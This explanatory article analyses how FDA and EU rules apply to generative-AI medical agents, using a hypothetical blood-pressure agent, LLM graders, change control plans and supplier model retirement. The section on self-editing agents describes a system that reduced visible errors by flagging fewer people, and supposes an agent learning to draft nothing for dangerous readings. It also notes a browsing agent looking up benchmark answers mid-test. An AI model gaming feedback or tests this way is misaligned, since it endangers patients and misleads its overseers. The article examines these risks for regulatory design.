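Public benchmarks can also overstate performance, especially for language models, whose vast training text may include the test questions and answers. A model can then score well by recalling those answers. FDA calls this data contamination. Innolitics reports that the agency also worries about tests that don't represent real patients and about saturation, where most products score so highly that the test no longer separates them.

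If a benchmark is online, a browsing agent may use its search tool to find the answers during the test. Testers could block those pages, but then they would no longer be testing the product exactly as customers use it.

One remedy is to keep the test questions secret. FDA has asked whether qualified third parties could hold sequestered datasets and carry out part of the testing. Using the same secret test for every product would also let reviewers compare scores and prevent makers from writing easy tests for themselves. The questions are hard to keep secret when a company rents its model, because every question passes through the supplier's computers. The contract would have to forbid the supplier from keeping the questions or training on them.

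A secret test also stops being independent once its results start to guide revisions, as Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) argue in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*. If the blood-pressure company fails, adjusts its instructions and tries again twenty times, its eventual pass may be due more to repeated attempts than to a better product. The organisation that holds the test would need to limit attempts or keep writing new cases.

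### Language models as graders

Someone also has to grade the results. If each of the 3,000 encounters involves eight tool calls, testers have 24,000 calls to check, as well as all the messages. Clinicians can't read that much for every release, so developers increasingly have a second language model grade the agent against a rubric. FDA appears willing to consider this, provided the grading model meets the same expectations of independence as a human expert.

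Ordinary code can check some of an agent's work, such as whether a dose calculation is correct or whether the agent requested a potassium result before it drafted a dose increase. A language model is useful when the check requires interpretation, such as deciding whether a message to a patient left out something important.

These graders miss omissions more than any other kind of error. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study in which eight grader designs did little better than chance at distinguishing a complete clinical note from the same note with one fact removed, though they were good at spotting added or altered facts. Small choices in setting up a grader can also greatly change its results. In an audit of three commercial products that write notes from consultations, researchers changed only the grader's instruction, and the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to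 79.0%.

Researchers evaluated a decision-support system for children's medicine. When they asked graders for a simple pass or fail, the graders passed between 89% and 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

A test with no flagged errors is weaker evidence of safety when the grader misses errors. If the grader catches half of all serious errors, 3,000 encounters without a flagged error are consistent with a true rate as high as about 1 in 500, instead of 1 in 1,000 with a grader that catches them all. If it catches only 11%, the best result in the children's study, the limit rises to about 1 in 110. If it catches none, the test sets no limit on the error rate, however many encounters it includes.

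Innolitics, which builds such grading systems for clients, is more optimistic. It suggests that people could mark 1,000 reports by hand to prepare a model that marks the other 9,000, with engineers and radiologists auditing the model and a second model checking the first. It proposed an acceptance rate above 95% as the standard for the audit. This would save experts a lot of time, but a high rate of agreement can hide the failures that matter. In an example from Abou Mrad and colleagues, five of 100 notes are unsafe, and a grader that misses all five can still agree with clinicians on the other 95. The audit should instead report how many of the unsafe outputs the grader found, which requires enough unsafe outputs to test it on.

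In the children's study, panels of several models agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single grader did, and the models agreed with one another more than with the physicians. Human graders are also an imperfect standard. When three urologists applied the same guidelines to transcripts of 124 consultations, they reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful.

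Relying on a grader can also do harm during development, because a team that keeps whichever version scores highest is optimizing its product for that grader's scores. In one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points when measured by one grader and by 13.1 when measured by another from a different model family. Correct diagnoses fell by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. A company that looked only at the first grader's score would have released a worse product. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want people who had no part in choosing the new version to compare it with the old one without knowing which is which.

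### Competence or a list of tasks?

The Chamber supports rigorous testing but objects to calling the result "competency", because the word suggests general, human-like ability. It proposes that makers name the clinical tasks a device should perform safely, such as gathering information, identifying treatment options or recognising when a patient needs urgent care. The tests would then show where the device is reliable, where it isn't and what remains uncertain. The Chamber also wants FDA to develop the standards with industry and standards bodies.

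The two sides differ less than their terms suggest, because several of the Chamber's tasks are among FDA's ten elements, and FDA would choose elements to fit the intended use. They disagree about how far a reader may generalise from a good result. An examining board assumes that a doctor who handles the sampled cases well can handle most of the others. Little evidence supports assuming this of language models, which recalled guidelines very well but did not do as well with individual patients. The Chamber is right on this point, and a product's label should name the tasks its maker tested.

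But testing an agent task by task can make it look safer than it is. If the blood-pressure agent performs each of eight steps correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes all eight without a mistake only about 92% of the time. Some failures also arise between steps. The agent might pass a test of record searches with the fourteen-month-old potassium result, because the result is real and belongs to the right patient. A test of dosing would supply a correct potassium level at the start. Only a test of the whole encounter would show the agent proposing a dose based on an old result.

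To list the tasks, the maker also has to know what they are. The blood-pressure company can write this list, but the maker of an assistant that accepts any request can't unless it first decides which requests to refuse.

### What counts as passing?

Lenz, writing on the FDA Law Blog, raises a more basic objection. Under the quality rules for devices, a maker first writes requirements for what the product must do, called *design inputs*, and then derives its acceptance criteria, or pass marks, from them. FDA discusses how to test generative devices against criteria set in advance, but not how to write the requirements for a product whose outputs vary and which may change continuously. Lenz argues that this question should come before risk grids and methods of assessment.

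Lenz also observes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially *verification* (checking that a product meets its specification) and *validation* (checking that it serves its users' needs). New names might only confuse companies that have to record their tests in a quality system built around the old ones. The old terms also make the missing step more obvious, because verification requires a specification and there isn't one.

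For part of an agent's work, the company can write good requirements without predicting which steps the agent will take. For example, it might require the agent to have read a potassium result from the past month before proposing a higher dose of lisinopril. That rule applies to all 430 million tool sequences, ordinary code can check it in every test, and the company can build it into the software so that the agent can't break it. Other requirements could set the largest permitted dose change or list symptoms that the agent must report to a clinician within an hour.

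A general-purpose agent must also respond appropriately to whatever the patient brings up, and this may be its most important requirement. It has no obvious pass mark, so the company would have to rely on panels of clinicians, who may disagree. The company can reduce this part of the test by turning more of the agent's job into fixed rules, but each rule makes the product more like UpDoc's fixed protocol.

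## Can changes approved in advance cover an agent that keeps changing?

Suppose the blood-pressure agent passes its tests and FDA authorises it. A month later, the company notices that patients often ignore the agent's question about missed doses, so a developer rewrites one sentence of the instructions to make the question friendlier. With the new wording, more patients admit to skipping tablets, and the agent proposes fewer dose increases. Because the edit changes people's treatment, the company has to work out whether it can release the new wording today or must go back to FDA first.

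### When a change needs a new submission

A company with a 510(k) clearance must file a new 510(k) before making a major change to the device's intended use or any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The test for devices with premarket approval is broader and covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains both tests. Companies record smaller changes in their quality systems, and companies with premarket approval also list them in periodic reports to FDA.

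The maker applies the test itself, and improvements count as much as any other change. A new colour scheme on the clinician's screen probably needs no submission, but a sentence in the agent's instructions that alters which patients get a higher dose probably does. A maker of X-ray software that releases one new version a year can manage this. A company that adjusts its agent's instructions every two weeks would have to apply the test 26 times a year, and if most changes needed a submission, it would always have one pending.

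### From a proposal to a statute

In an April 2019 discussion paper on machine-learning software, FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) to avoid repeated submissions. The maker would list its intended changes in the original application, along with the tests each change had to pass. In December 2022 Congress gave these plans an explicit legal basis by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

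Under Title 21 of the U.S. Code, a maker needs no new 510(k) or approval supplement for a change that is consistent with a plan FDA has cleared or approved. FDA may accept a plan only if the device remains safe and effective without the planned changes. A cleared device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate.

The requirement that the device be safe without the changes stops a company from selling a weak product on the promise of later improvements. But it fits agents poorly, because an agent may become unsafe if it doesn't change. This could happen if a medical society withdraws a treatment recommendation and nobody updates the blood-pressure agent. FDA is unlikely to read the requirement that strictly, since most medical software goes out of date, but an agent may go out of date much faster than a program that looks for collapsed lungs.

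Congress also required competitors to use only the version of a device that FDA originally reviewed as a predicate, until FDA clears a changed version in a later submission. Otherwise, one product could change under its plan, a second could gain clearance by resembling the changed version, and a third could gain clearance by resembling the second after further changes.

Section 515C mentions approved and cleared devices but not those that come through De Novo, the likely route for an agent that resembles nothing on the market. FDA also accepts plans in De Novo requests, relying on its power to classify new types of device. It expects to write special controls for these devices, and the controls may include requirements for the plan. The first company to take an agent through De Novo could therefore shape the rules on changes for its competitors.

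### What a plan contains

FDA issued its final guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024. The current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts.

The *description of modifications* lists the changes. FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify and validate, each with its expected effect on performance. The maker also states how often it expects to make them, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every customer will get the same version. "Reword the question about missed doses, without adding new questions or changing when the agent proposes a dose" is closer to what FDA wants than "Improve the agent's conversations," which would be too vague.

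The *modification protocol* describes how the maker will develop, test and release each change, including the data, any retraining, the performance tests and their pass marks, and what users will be told. If a change fails its test and the maker can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, the maker must record the failure and leave the change out.

The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. For example, a friendlier question might get more honest answers, and a new reminder might get faster ones, but together they might annoy patients into muting the agent.

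A plan lets the maker make the changes it lists, but only by the methods it describes. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan lists this change, but the company has to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing the right answers) from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new submission. Departing from a plan generally makes a device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, which allows FDA to seek its seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission too.

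### The limit of intended use

Changes under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. FDA generally also wants them to stay within the *indications for use*, the more detailed statement of which condition the device addresses and in which patients. In FDA's examples, a company may retrain software that spots misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays so that it finds more of them. But the company needs a new submission if it trains the software on the same images to detect collapsed lungs, even if the new function is just as accurate.

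FDA cites section 515C for this limit, but that section doesn't mention "intended use". For cleared devices, the limit follows from substantial equivalence, because a device must have the same intended use as its predicate. For approved devices, it depends more on FDA's reading of the law. FDA argues that it would struggle to judge in advance whether a device would be safe for most new indications, a point that is hard to dispute.

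Because of this limit, makers must choose how broadly to state a product's purpose. If the blood-pressure company states its purpose as "adjusting lisinopril in adults with high blood pressure", adding a second drug falls outside it. If the purpose is "managing medication for high blood pressure in adults", the company could list additional drugs in its plan, much as UpDoc's plan allows new types of insulin, but it would need more evidence to support the broader purpose before its first sale. A maker whose agent accepts any medical request would have to set limits on the agent's purpose before it could usefully check whether a change falls within them.

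Language models also acquire abilities that nobody planned. In another of FDA's examples, a company retrains software that detects when intensive-care patients become unstable and finds that it can now predict instability. The company needs a new submission before it can claim this ability. But an agent can start using a new ability without the company claiming it. Suppose the blood-pressure company switches to a newer model and the agent begins to interpret photographs of heart tracings that patients send it. The stated purpose is unchanged, and a test suite limited to blood pressure would miss the new behaviour. The plan should therefore include tests of whether the agent still declines work outside its purpose.

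### Seven changes to the blood-pressure agent

FDA wrote the guidance mainly for products built on machine learning, which typically change when a model is retrained on more data. An agent has more parts that can change. FDA hasn't ruled on a product like this one, so the placements below are inferences from its examples.

| Change | Who or what causes it | Could a plan cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions | The company | Yes, for listed kinds of edit |
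| New retrieval sources | The company | Yes, if each source meets criteria in the plan |
| A new tool | The company | Sometimes |
| Retrained weights (the model's learned numbers) | The company, if it trains its own copy | Yes, this is the standard case |
| A replaced foundation model | The company or its supplier | Possibly, if the company controls the switch |
| Accumulated memory | Everyday use | Only if the company tests lessons before the agent applies them to other patients |
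| Altered web pages | Website owners | No, unless the agent uses saved copies |

For retrieval sources, the closest comparison is FDA's example of software that analyses skin lesions. The plan in that example lets the maker extend the software to new smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, but not to a heat-sensing camera, which is a different technology. The blood-pressure company could likewise limit new sources to guidelines that national medical societies published in the past five years, and require the agent to pass a test with each one. Adding a patient forum would need a new submission because it is a different kind of source.

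Changes to the agent's tools vary more in how well they suit a plan. Letting the agent read a second brand of blood-pressure cuff gives it the same kind of input from another machine, which FDA lists among the changes that may suit a plan. Connecting the agent to the pharmacy would remove the clinician who signs its drafts. In FDA's skin example, which is similar, the maker wants to offer the software directly to patients instead of to primary care clinicians. That change needs a new submission because it brings risks that the plan didn't consider.

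Replacing the foundation model is probably the change that companies most want to make, since suppliers release better models every few months. It is also hard to describe in the way FDA asks. "Replace the model with its successor" doesn't describe how the agent's behavior will change, and a new model may read laboratory names differently, call tools in another order and respond differently to reports of chest pain. A sensible protocol would therefore repeat almost all the original testing. Even so, a plan would spare the company the wait for FDA's decision, which could matter if the supplier retires the old model at short notice.

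FDA hasn't settled how to treat such replacements. Arnold & Porter report that the agency's August paper covered options ranging from a note in the maker's quality system to FDA authorisation before each change. The agency named PCCPs as one possible mechanism for certain anticipated changes. If the supplier updates the model without giving the maker a choice, a PCCP can't help, because the change reaches patients before anyone has run the plan's protocol.

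Remembering facts about one patient is different from learning lessons to apply to others. If the agent remembers that a patient stopped a drug because of a cough, it has gained a fact about that patient, much as it would from a new blood test. The product hasn't changed. But the agent might conclude from many conversations that patients who report dizziness usually drink too little water, and apply that lesson to the next patient. It would then treat new patients differently from the version FDA reviewed, although nobody at the company had decided on the change.

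Some researchers want agents to learn in this way. *Beyond Federated Learning* (Li, Funk and Saeed, 2026) proposes that agents at different hospitals share abstracted records of their reasoning and its results, so that a rural clinic's agent could learn from a specialist centre's. The paper lists how this continuous learning would fit FDA's requirements for PCCPs as an open question. FDA allows plans that give different sites different updates, provided the maker explains which local conditions justify them. But if the agents at 200 clinics each learned different things, the maker would have 200 versions to test.

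### Changes that nobody decides on

Section 515C covers "planned changes that may be made to the device". The company can plan a new instruction, but not a cardiology society's revision of a web page. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) therefore works only for changes that the company decides to make, or that its software makes within limits the company has set.

The company can control when some outside changes take effect. It can save copies of approved web pages and let the agent search only those. Replacing the copies is then a change of retrieval sources, with a date, a test and a person responsible. The company can also pay its supplier to keep a fixed version of the model available, and it can hold the agent's general lessons in a queue until someone has tested them.

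Each of these measures makes the agent slower to adapt. If the company refreshes its saved pages once a month, the agent could rely on a withdrawn recommendation for up to a month. A live search might find the correction on the first day, but it might instead find an unreliable source, such as a supplement seller's blog. For drug doses, saved copies seem the better choice, with a separate process for urgent safety warnings. But an agent that works only from saved pages no longer browses the web in the usual sense, so the plan covers it partly because the company removed the feature that was hardest to control.

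### Testing an update

FDA leaves the pass marks to each plan, but its patient-monitor example shows a common form. The maker retrains the software to reduce false alarms and must show that sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. This is a *non-inferiority* test, which requires evidence that the new version isn't worse by more than the margin, a weaker standard than showing that it is equally good.

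Suppose the blood-pressure company's plan sets a margin of 2 percentage points. The old version handled 950 of 1,000 test cases correctly, or 95%, and the new version handled 940 of a different 1,000, or 94%. The loss of 1 point looks acceptable, but both scores depend on which cases happened to be in the samples. For two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000 + 0.94 × 0.06 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0102

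or about 1 point. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about −3 to +1. The new version could plausibly be 3 points worse, and the update fails. The result doesn't show that the new version is worse, either, because the interval includes zero.

More cases would narrow the interval. If the scores stayed at 95% and 94%, the company would need about 4,000 cases for each version before it could rule out a loss of 2 points. It could use fewer cases by running both versions on the same 1,000. Suppose the new version fails 15 cases that the old one got right and fixes 5 that the old one got wrong. The scores are still 95% and 94%, but the versions differ on only 20 cases, and the interval shrinks to between −1.9 and −0.1 points. The update passes, even though the whole interval is below zero, which means the new version is measurably worse than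 the old one.

A company might reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy in return for fewer false alarms or a much faster reply. But small losses can add up. If the company compares each update only with the one before and allows a 1-point loss each time, five updates can all pass and leave the agent 5 points worse. FDA recommends comparing a modified device with both the original and the latest version, which would catch the decline.

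An average also doesn't show which patients the new errors affect. If all 15 affect patients with kidney disease, a loss of 1 point overall could mean serious harm for that group. Abou Mrad and colleagues want makers to assess harms and subgroups separately, and to set conditions in advance for returning to the previous version. For a narrow, low-risk change, they would accept a blinded comparison on stored cases and a monitored release, but they want a prospective evaluation for broad, high-risk changes that are difficult to reverse.

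Frequent updates make this testing expensive. A company that released an update every two weeks and never reused a test case would need 26,000 new cases a year. Developers are likely to use language models to grade the results. Abou Mrad and colleagues note that FDA's guidance calls for justified reference standards but sets no thresholds for validating such graders. They also note that the August paper doesn't specify what evidence a change needs if it was selected using a grader's scores. They propose that makers document an independent clinical evaluation of each such change as part of the modification protocol.

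### How the European rules treat changes

Under the Medical Device Regulation, makers must tell their notified body about planned substantial changes to their quality system or range of devices. For class III devices, the notified body must approve any change that could affect safety and performance or the conditions for using the device. The term *significant change* has a narrower role in the regulation's transitional rules. Devices certified under the older directives may stay on sale for a limited period, but only if their design and intended purpose don't change significantly.

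The regulation has no counterpart to section 515C. A maker can agree with its notified body on how to handle routine updates, but it has no statutory right to make a listed set of significant changes without further review.

The EU AI Act comes closer to the American approach for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 3(23) defines a *substantial modification* as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, points to Article 43(4), under which changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

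Like a PCCP, this provision covers only changes that someone foresaw. The blood-pressure company could describe a limited form of learning in its documentation, but not whatever its supplier or a medical society might do next year. The AI Act also leaves the duties under the Medical Device Regulation in place, so a change that the company had properly determined in advance under the Act could still need the notified body's approval as a change to a medical device.

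### Agents that edit themselves

FDA's guidance expressly covers models that software updates automatically, which it calls continuous learning. FDA will consider plans for such updates, but it advises makers to set boundaries on them and will take account of its own experience with such plans. It had little such experience when the guidance came out. A company that argued from the guidance that PCCPs already solve the problem of self-changing agents would overstate FDA's position.

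The stronger objection is that an agent free to rewrite its own instructions has no list of planned changes. If the plan allows any edit that improves the agent's results, FDA has nothing specific to review, and if it lists the edits, the agent can no longer change freely. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of medical imaging agents, describes self-improvement in clinical use as a goal that has not yet been reached. Regulators therefore still have time to decide which kinds of self-improvement to allow.

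One answer is to build the agent so that it can change itself only in listed ways, and only after each change passes a fixed test. Akhtyamov developed such a design for credit checks. The model's weights stay frozen, and the system may alter only its *harness*, meaning its instructions, how it calls tools and how it combines components from a fixed library. Every proposed edit goes through one gate, which records the edit and its test results before the edit takes effect. A reviewer can then see what changed and reverse it.

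Akhtyamov tested the gate in a simulation of a lender that screens customers, after a regulator reinterprets the rule for flagging them. The gate accepted only edits that significantly reduced errors and made no more than 0.5% of previously correct cases wrong. In 90 runs, it accepted 144 of 7,449 proposed edits, and none of them increased errors on historical cases held back from the gate. A comparison system accepted any edit that reduced the visible errors in recent cases. It accepted 550 edits, of which 309 were harmful, and in 49 of the 90 runs it ended up missing more than 10% of the customers it should have flagged.

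The comparison system failed because of the feedback it received. Analysts reviewed every customer it flagged, so they always saw false alarms, but they checked only 5% of the customers it cleared. The system could therefore reduce its visible errors by flagging fewer people. The blood-pressure agent would get similar feedback, because clinicians reject its bad drafts but rarely see the dangerous readings for which it drafted nothing. If it edited itself to reduce rejections, it might learn not to draft anything, even when a reading is dangerous.

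The simulation is much simpler than a medical agent. It contained no language model. A fixed rule made the screening decisions, a program picked edits from a short list, and the component library always included the right solution. The historical cases were also so similar to the gate's own test cases that finding no harmful edits is weak evidence, though the contrast with the ungated system is more informative. Akhtyamov acknowledges that the design can't prevent a supplier from changing the model underneath the harness, and that a language model writing free text would propose edits well outside the list.

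Even a short list allows many versions. If the blood-pressure company let its agent adjust ten settings with three options each, the agent could reach 59,049 combinations. The company couldn't test them all before release, so it would have to test each one as the agent reached it. An agent can also produce candidates much faster than a human team, which gives bad edits more chances to pass by luck. About one time in 40, a non-inferiority test based on a 95% interval passes a version that is worse by exactly the margin. If the agent proposed 40 such versions and the company tested each on fresh cases, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 64%. A plan for a self-editing agent therefore needs to limit attempts or make the test stricter as they accumulate.

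A fixed test also becomes outdated when medicine changes. When Akhtyamov left the old rule's answers in the test cases, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposed edits, including the correct one all 470 times it came up. If a new guideline lowered the blood-pressure target from 140 to 130, such a gate would likewise reject an agent that adopted the new target, because the test would still treat 140 as correct. The company would have to rewrite the answers first, and FDA's ventilator example shows that using a different reference standard from the one in the protocol can require a new submission.

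A plan could allow for this by naming the guideline that determines the right answers and the people who will turn each new edition into test cases. FDA already asks makers how their data will keep up with changes in clinical practice. A mistake in the test cases would be serious, because the gate would accept edits that moved the agent towards wrong answers and reject edits that corrected it.

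## Who answers for a model that the device maker does not control?

The blood-pressure company writes its agent's instructions and chooses its sources, but it rents the foundation model. Under device law, the company is still responsible if the model misreads a potassium result and the error harms a patient, as it would be for any part it buys. It therefore has to control its supplier, much as an infusion pump company has to choose its motor supplier carefully and check the motors when they arrive.

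### How makers control bought-in parts

Since February 2026, FDA's Quality Management System Regulation has required device makers to follow ISO 13485, the international standard for medical device quality systems. Makers must set criteria for choosing suppliers, monitor their performance and verify what they deliver, with more scrutiny for parts that carry more risk. Where applicable, they also need a written agreement that the supplier will give notice before making changes that could stop the part from meeting the maker's requirements. The regulation doesn't bind companies that make only components, so FDA influences them mostly through their contracts with device makers. European makers have similar duties, and a notified body may make unannounced visits to their suppliers where appropriate.

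The software standard, IEC 62304, covers software that the device maker didn't write for the device or can't get adequate development records for, known as *software of unknown provenance*, or SOUP. The maker records the title, supplier and exact version of each SOUP item, and states what it must do and what it needs to run. For riskier software, the maker also reviews the supplier's published list of known faults. The maker's maintenance plan has to cover SOUP upgrades, fixes and obsolescence.

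These steps work well for a database program. Version 3.2 of the program is a file on the device maker's own server, and it behaves the same way until somebody replaces it. The maker can require it to return exactly the value that was stored, and can look up its known bugs. If the supplier stops supporting version 3.2, the file still runs.

A hosted foundation model is harder to manage this way. The supplier may publish a document describing the model's general weaknesses, but nobody can list all the questions it gets wrong. Suppliers also disclose little of their training data. MedTech Dive reports that building on another company's model could leave both the device maker and FDA unsure how it works. At FDA's November 2024 advisory meeting, an agency scientist listed foundation models from outside the device maker among the challenges for regulatory science, according to RAPS.

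A model's version number is also less informative than a database's. Hall Render notes that a third party's model may affect what the device refuses to answer and how it formats its output. The supplier runs the computers too, and a fault in them can change the answers even when the model stays the same. In September 2025 Anthropic, which supplies the Claude models, reported that three infrastructure faults had degraded Claude's answers over the previous weeks. One affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour.

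A device maker could easily miss the start of such a fault. Lenz observes that the quality rules require verification after release when a design changes, but a generative product's performance may drift without any distinct change. Innolitics asked FDA in 2024 whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough to catch a cloud supplier's unannounced changes. If the test made 200 requests, a fault affecting 16% of requests would spoil about 32 answers, which the company would probably notice. A fault affecting 0.8% would spoil one or two on average, and none on about one night in five.

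### When the supplier retires the model

Developers do at least give a date when they retire a model. Under its published policy in 2025, Anthropic promised customers at least 60 days' notice before it retired a publicly released model. Requests to the model would fail once it was retired. On 13 August 2025 Anthropic announced the retirement of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it retired them 76 days later, when the newer one was about a year old. Users of Claude 3 Opus got just over six months' notice.

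Suppose the blood-pressure company gets the minimum notice. On 1 March, the supplier emails to say that 30 April is the last day it will offer the version that FDA reviewed. The company records the notice and finds that nearly all of the agent's functions depend on the model. It then connects the supplier's recommended successor to a test system and repeats the tests from its original submission.

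By mid-March the results show that the new model recognises laboratory names better but asks about missed doses less often, so it proposes more dose increases for patients who are simply skipping tablets. A developer rewrites the instructions so that the model asks about missed doses again. Because that edit could affect other answers, the company reruns the tests. Its clinicians finish grading on 10 April.

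If the company's change control plan covers the switch, it can release the new version on 10 April, 20 days before the old model stops working. If the switch needs a new 510(k), the company files it that day. FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers, so a decision might come on 9 July, 70 days after the old model stops working.

During those ten weeks, the company would have to switch the agent off or run it on a model that FDA hasn't authorised for this device. Switching it off complies with the law but can also hurt patients. A patient whose blood pressure averages 152/94 may stay on 10 milligrams of lisinopril because the clinic relies on the agent to check the cuff readings. At a minimum, the company needs a tested shutdown procedure for telling patients the service has stopped and returning every open case to a named clinician.

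### Pin, host, contract or switch

The company could reduce this risk before it sells anything, most easily by *pinning* the model, which means calling a dated version instead of a name that always points to the newest one. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate pinning and notice of changes now. Pinning prevents a surprise replacement only until the dated version is retired, and it wouldn't have prevented Anthropic's infrastructure faults.

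The company has much more control if it downloads a model with *open weights* and runs it on computers it manages, because no supplier can then withdraw the version that passed the tests. The company then has to secure the servers and keep them running, and it may have to accept a less capable model. It probably still won't know what was in the training data. A frozen model also won't stay safe indefinitely, because its medical knowledge will become outdated, and if somebody discovers a dangerous weakness, the company may have to fix it alone.

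A contract can lengthen the notice period. In the example, testing took 40 days and review 90, so the company needs at least 130 days' notice, more than twice Anthropic's promised minimum, and more if FDA asks questions. Hall Render suggests that device companies also look at audit rights, service commitments, incident response and contingency plans in these contracts. A hospital chain or a large device company might get such terms, but a small company that brings the supplier little revenue may be offered only the standard ones. If the supplier breaks the contract, compensation won't keep the agent running.

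The last option is to have a second supplier ready. The company would test the agent on both models and seek authorisation for both configurations at the start, so it could switch patients to the other model in a day. But instructions tuned for one model may work badly with another, so the company would have to test every later edit on both.

For an agent that proposes doses, it seems best to run the full service on a pinned model with a long notice period and keep a self-hosted model in reserve for a smaller job. The reserve model might only collect readings, ask about symptoms and alert the clinic to dangerous values. It would need to pass the tests for those tasks alone, and patients would still have some monitoring if the main model became unavailable.

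### A confidential file at FDA

Under any of these options, FDA learns little about how the supplier built the model. In its August discussion paper, FDA proposed a voluntary *Foundation Model Device Master File*. A model developer, or a platform that provides access to the model, would send confidential information directly to FDA. With the file owner's permission, a device maker could then refer to the file in its own submission.

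FDA already runs a master file programme for devices, and according to Innolitics, agency staff suggested using it for a foundation model as early as 2024. Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compares this to drug regulation, where a manufacturer of gel capsules may not want to reveal its recipe to the drug companies that buy its capsules, but FDA needs the recipe to assess a drug sold in them.

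The file could describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known limitations and its guardrails. FDA also suggests including ways the model can fail in health care, benchmark results for different groups of patients, commitments to announce updates, and whether audit logs are available. If twenty device makers used the same model, the supplier could describe it once, and FDA's reviewers would use the same description each time.

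According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective. Covington notes that the FDA wants makers to evaluate the finished device, since the model alone doesn't determine the risk.

Confidentiality is a bigger problem for models than for capsules. Suppose the file shows that the model sometimes confuses units in laboratory results. FDA's reviewer could read this, but the blood-pressure company, which has to write the risk analysis and design the safeguards, could not. The reviewer might ask for more tests of unit conversion without being free to explain why. A model supplier also changes its product much more often than a capsule maker is likely to, so a file on last year's version would be little help in assessing the next one. To be useful, the file would need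 a separate entry for each version, and the supplier would have to tell device makers about safety problems directly.

### Would suppliers file?

In a passage that Innolitics quotes, FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Medical device makers are a small part of the market for a general-purpose model. Preparing a file takes work, and a supplier may hesitate to tell a federal agency in detail where its training data came from. Promising to announce updates could also slow its releases. Suppliers that sell general assistants to the public have another reason for caution, because a file listing supported medical uses might count as evidence that they intend their products for those uses.

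Innolitics expects openness to become a selling point, because devices built on a well-documented model would be easier to clear. That could persuade a supplier trying to win health care business, but it is less likely to persuade one that device makers will choose anyway. FDA could strengthen the incentive by saying which tests a device maker may skip when it refers to a good file, though it should be reluctant to waive any that involve the finished product.

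Model suppliers have given FDA their views through trade associations. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) draws on feedback from foundation model providers, device makers and health systems. It favors testing devices on defined tasks and argues that the use of generative AI shouldn't by itself determine whether a function is a device. Both positions suit suppliers because they keep FDA's attention on the finished product.

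The Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2025) told FDA that it represents leading developers of foundation models. In a separate letter on generative devices, CTA asked the agency to check first whether existing oversight already covers them, and to avoid requirements so restrictive that they block new uses. Both letters predate the master file proposal. CTA was arguing for light regulation in general, which gives little reason to expect suppliers to volunteer their training records.

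Others want to settle who is accountable. Pennic (2026) reports in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* that ATA Action, the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, called for manufacturer accountability in its comment. Under device law, the manufacturer is the blood-pressure company. The provider groups in Vaidya's report want "tech companies" held responsible, which could mean that company or its much larger supplier. The difference matters to a hospital because a small device maker may be unable to correct the model or pay for the harm it causes.

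### What European law requires of model suppliers

The EU AI Act places some duties directly on the supplier. Article 53, which has applied to new models since August 2025, requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on their models enough technical information to understand what the models can and can't do and to meet their own obligations. Suppliers may still protect trade secrets. Suppliers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine suppliers that don't comply.

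An annex to the Act sets out the minimum content, which overlaps only partly with what FDA would like to see in a master file.

| | FDA's proposed master file | AI Act, minimum for companies building on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory? | No | Yes, with an exemption for some open models |
| Who receives it | FDA | The company building on the model |
| Architecture | Included | Included |
| Training data | Origin | Type, origin and selection methods, where applicable |
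| Failures in health care | Included | Not listed |
| Results for different patient groups | Included | Not listed |
| Notice of updates | Included | Not listed |

The European approach gives the information to the company that has to manage the risk, which is an advantage over a file that only FDA can read. But the blood-pressure company could receive everything on the minimum list and still not know how often the model misses a dangerous symptom or how long the current version will stay available.

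Article 25 of the EU AI Act could fill some of these gaps. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. A device maker could use this to ask for version histories or test access. However, the Act's high-risk duties don't yet apply to medical devices, and Article 25 doesn't set a minimum notice period for retiring a model, so a small device maker would still have to negotiate one.

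Open models complicate both articles. Suppliers of free and open-source models needn't provide the Article 53 documentation unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A device maker that hosts an open model itself to control which version it uses may therefore receive less information about the model. Article 25 exempts most free and open-source components from the written agreement, but not general-purpose models, so the maker would apparently need an agreement with a developer that may only have posted the model for download.

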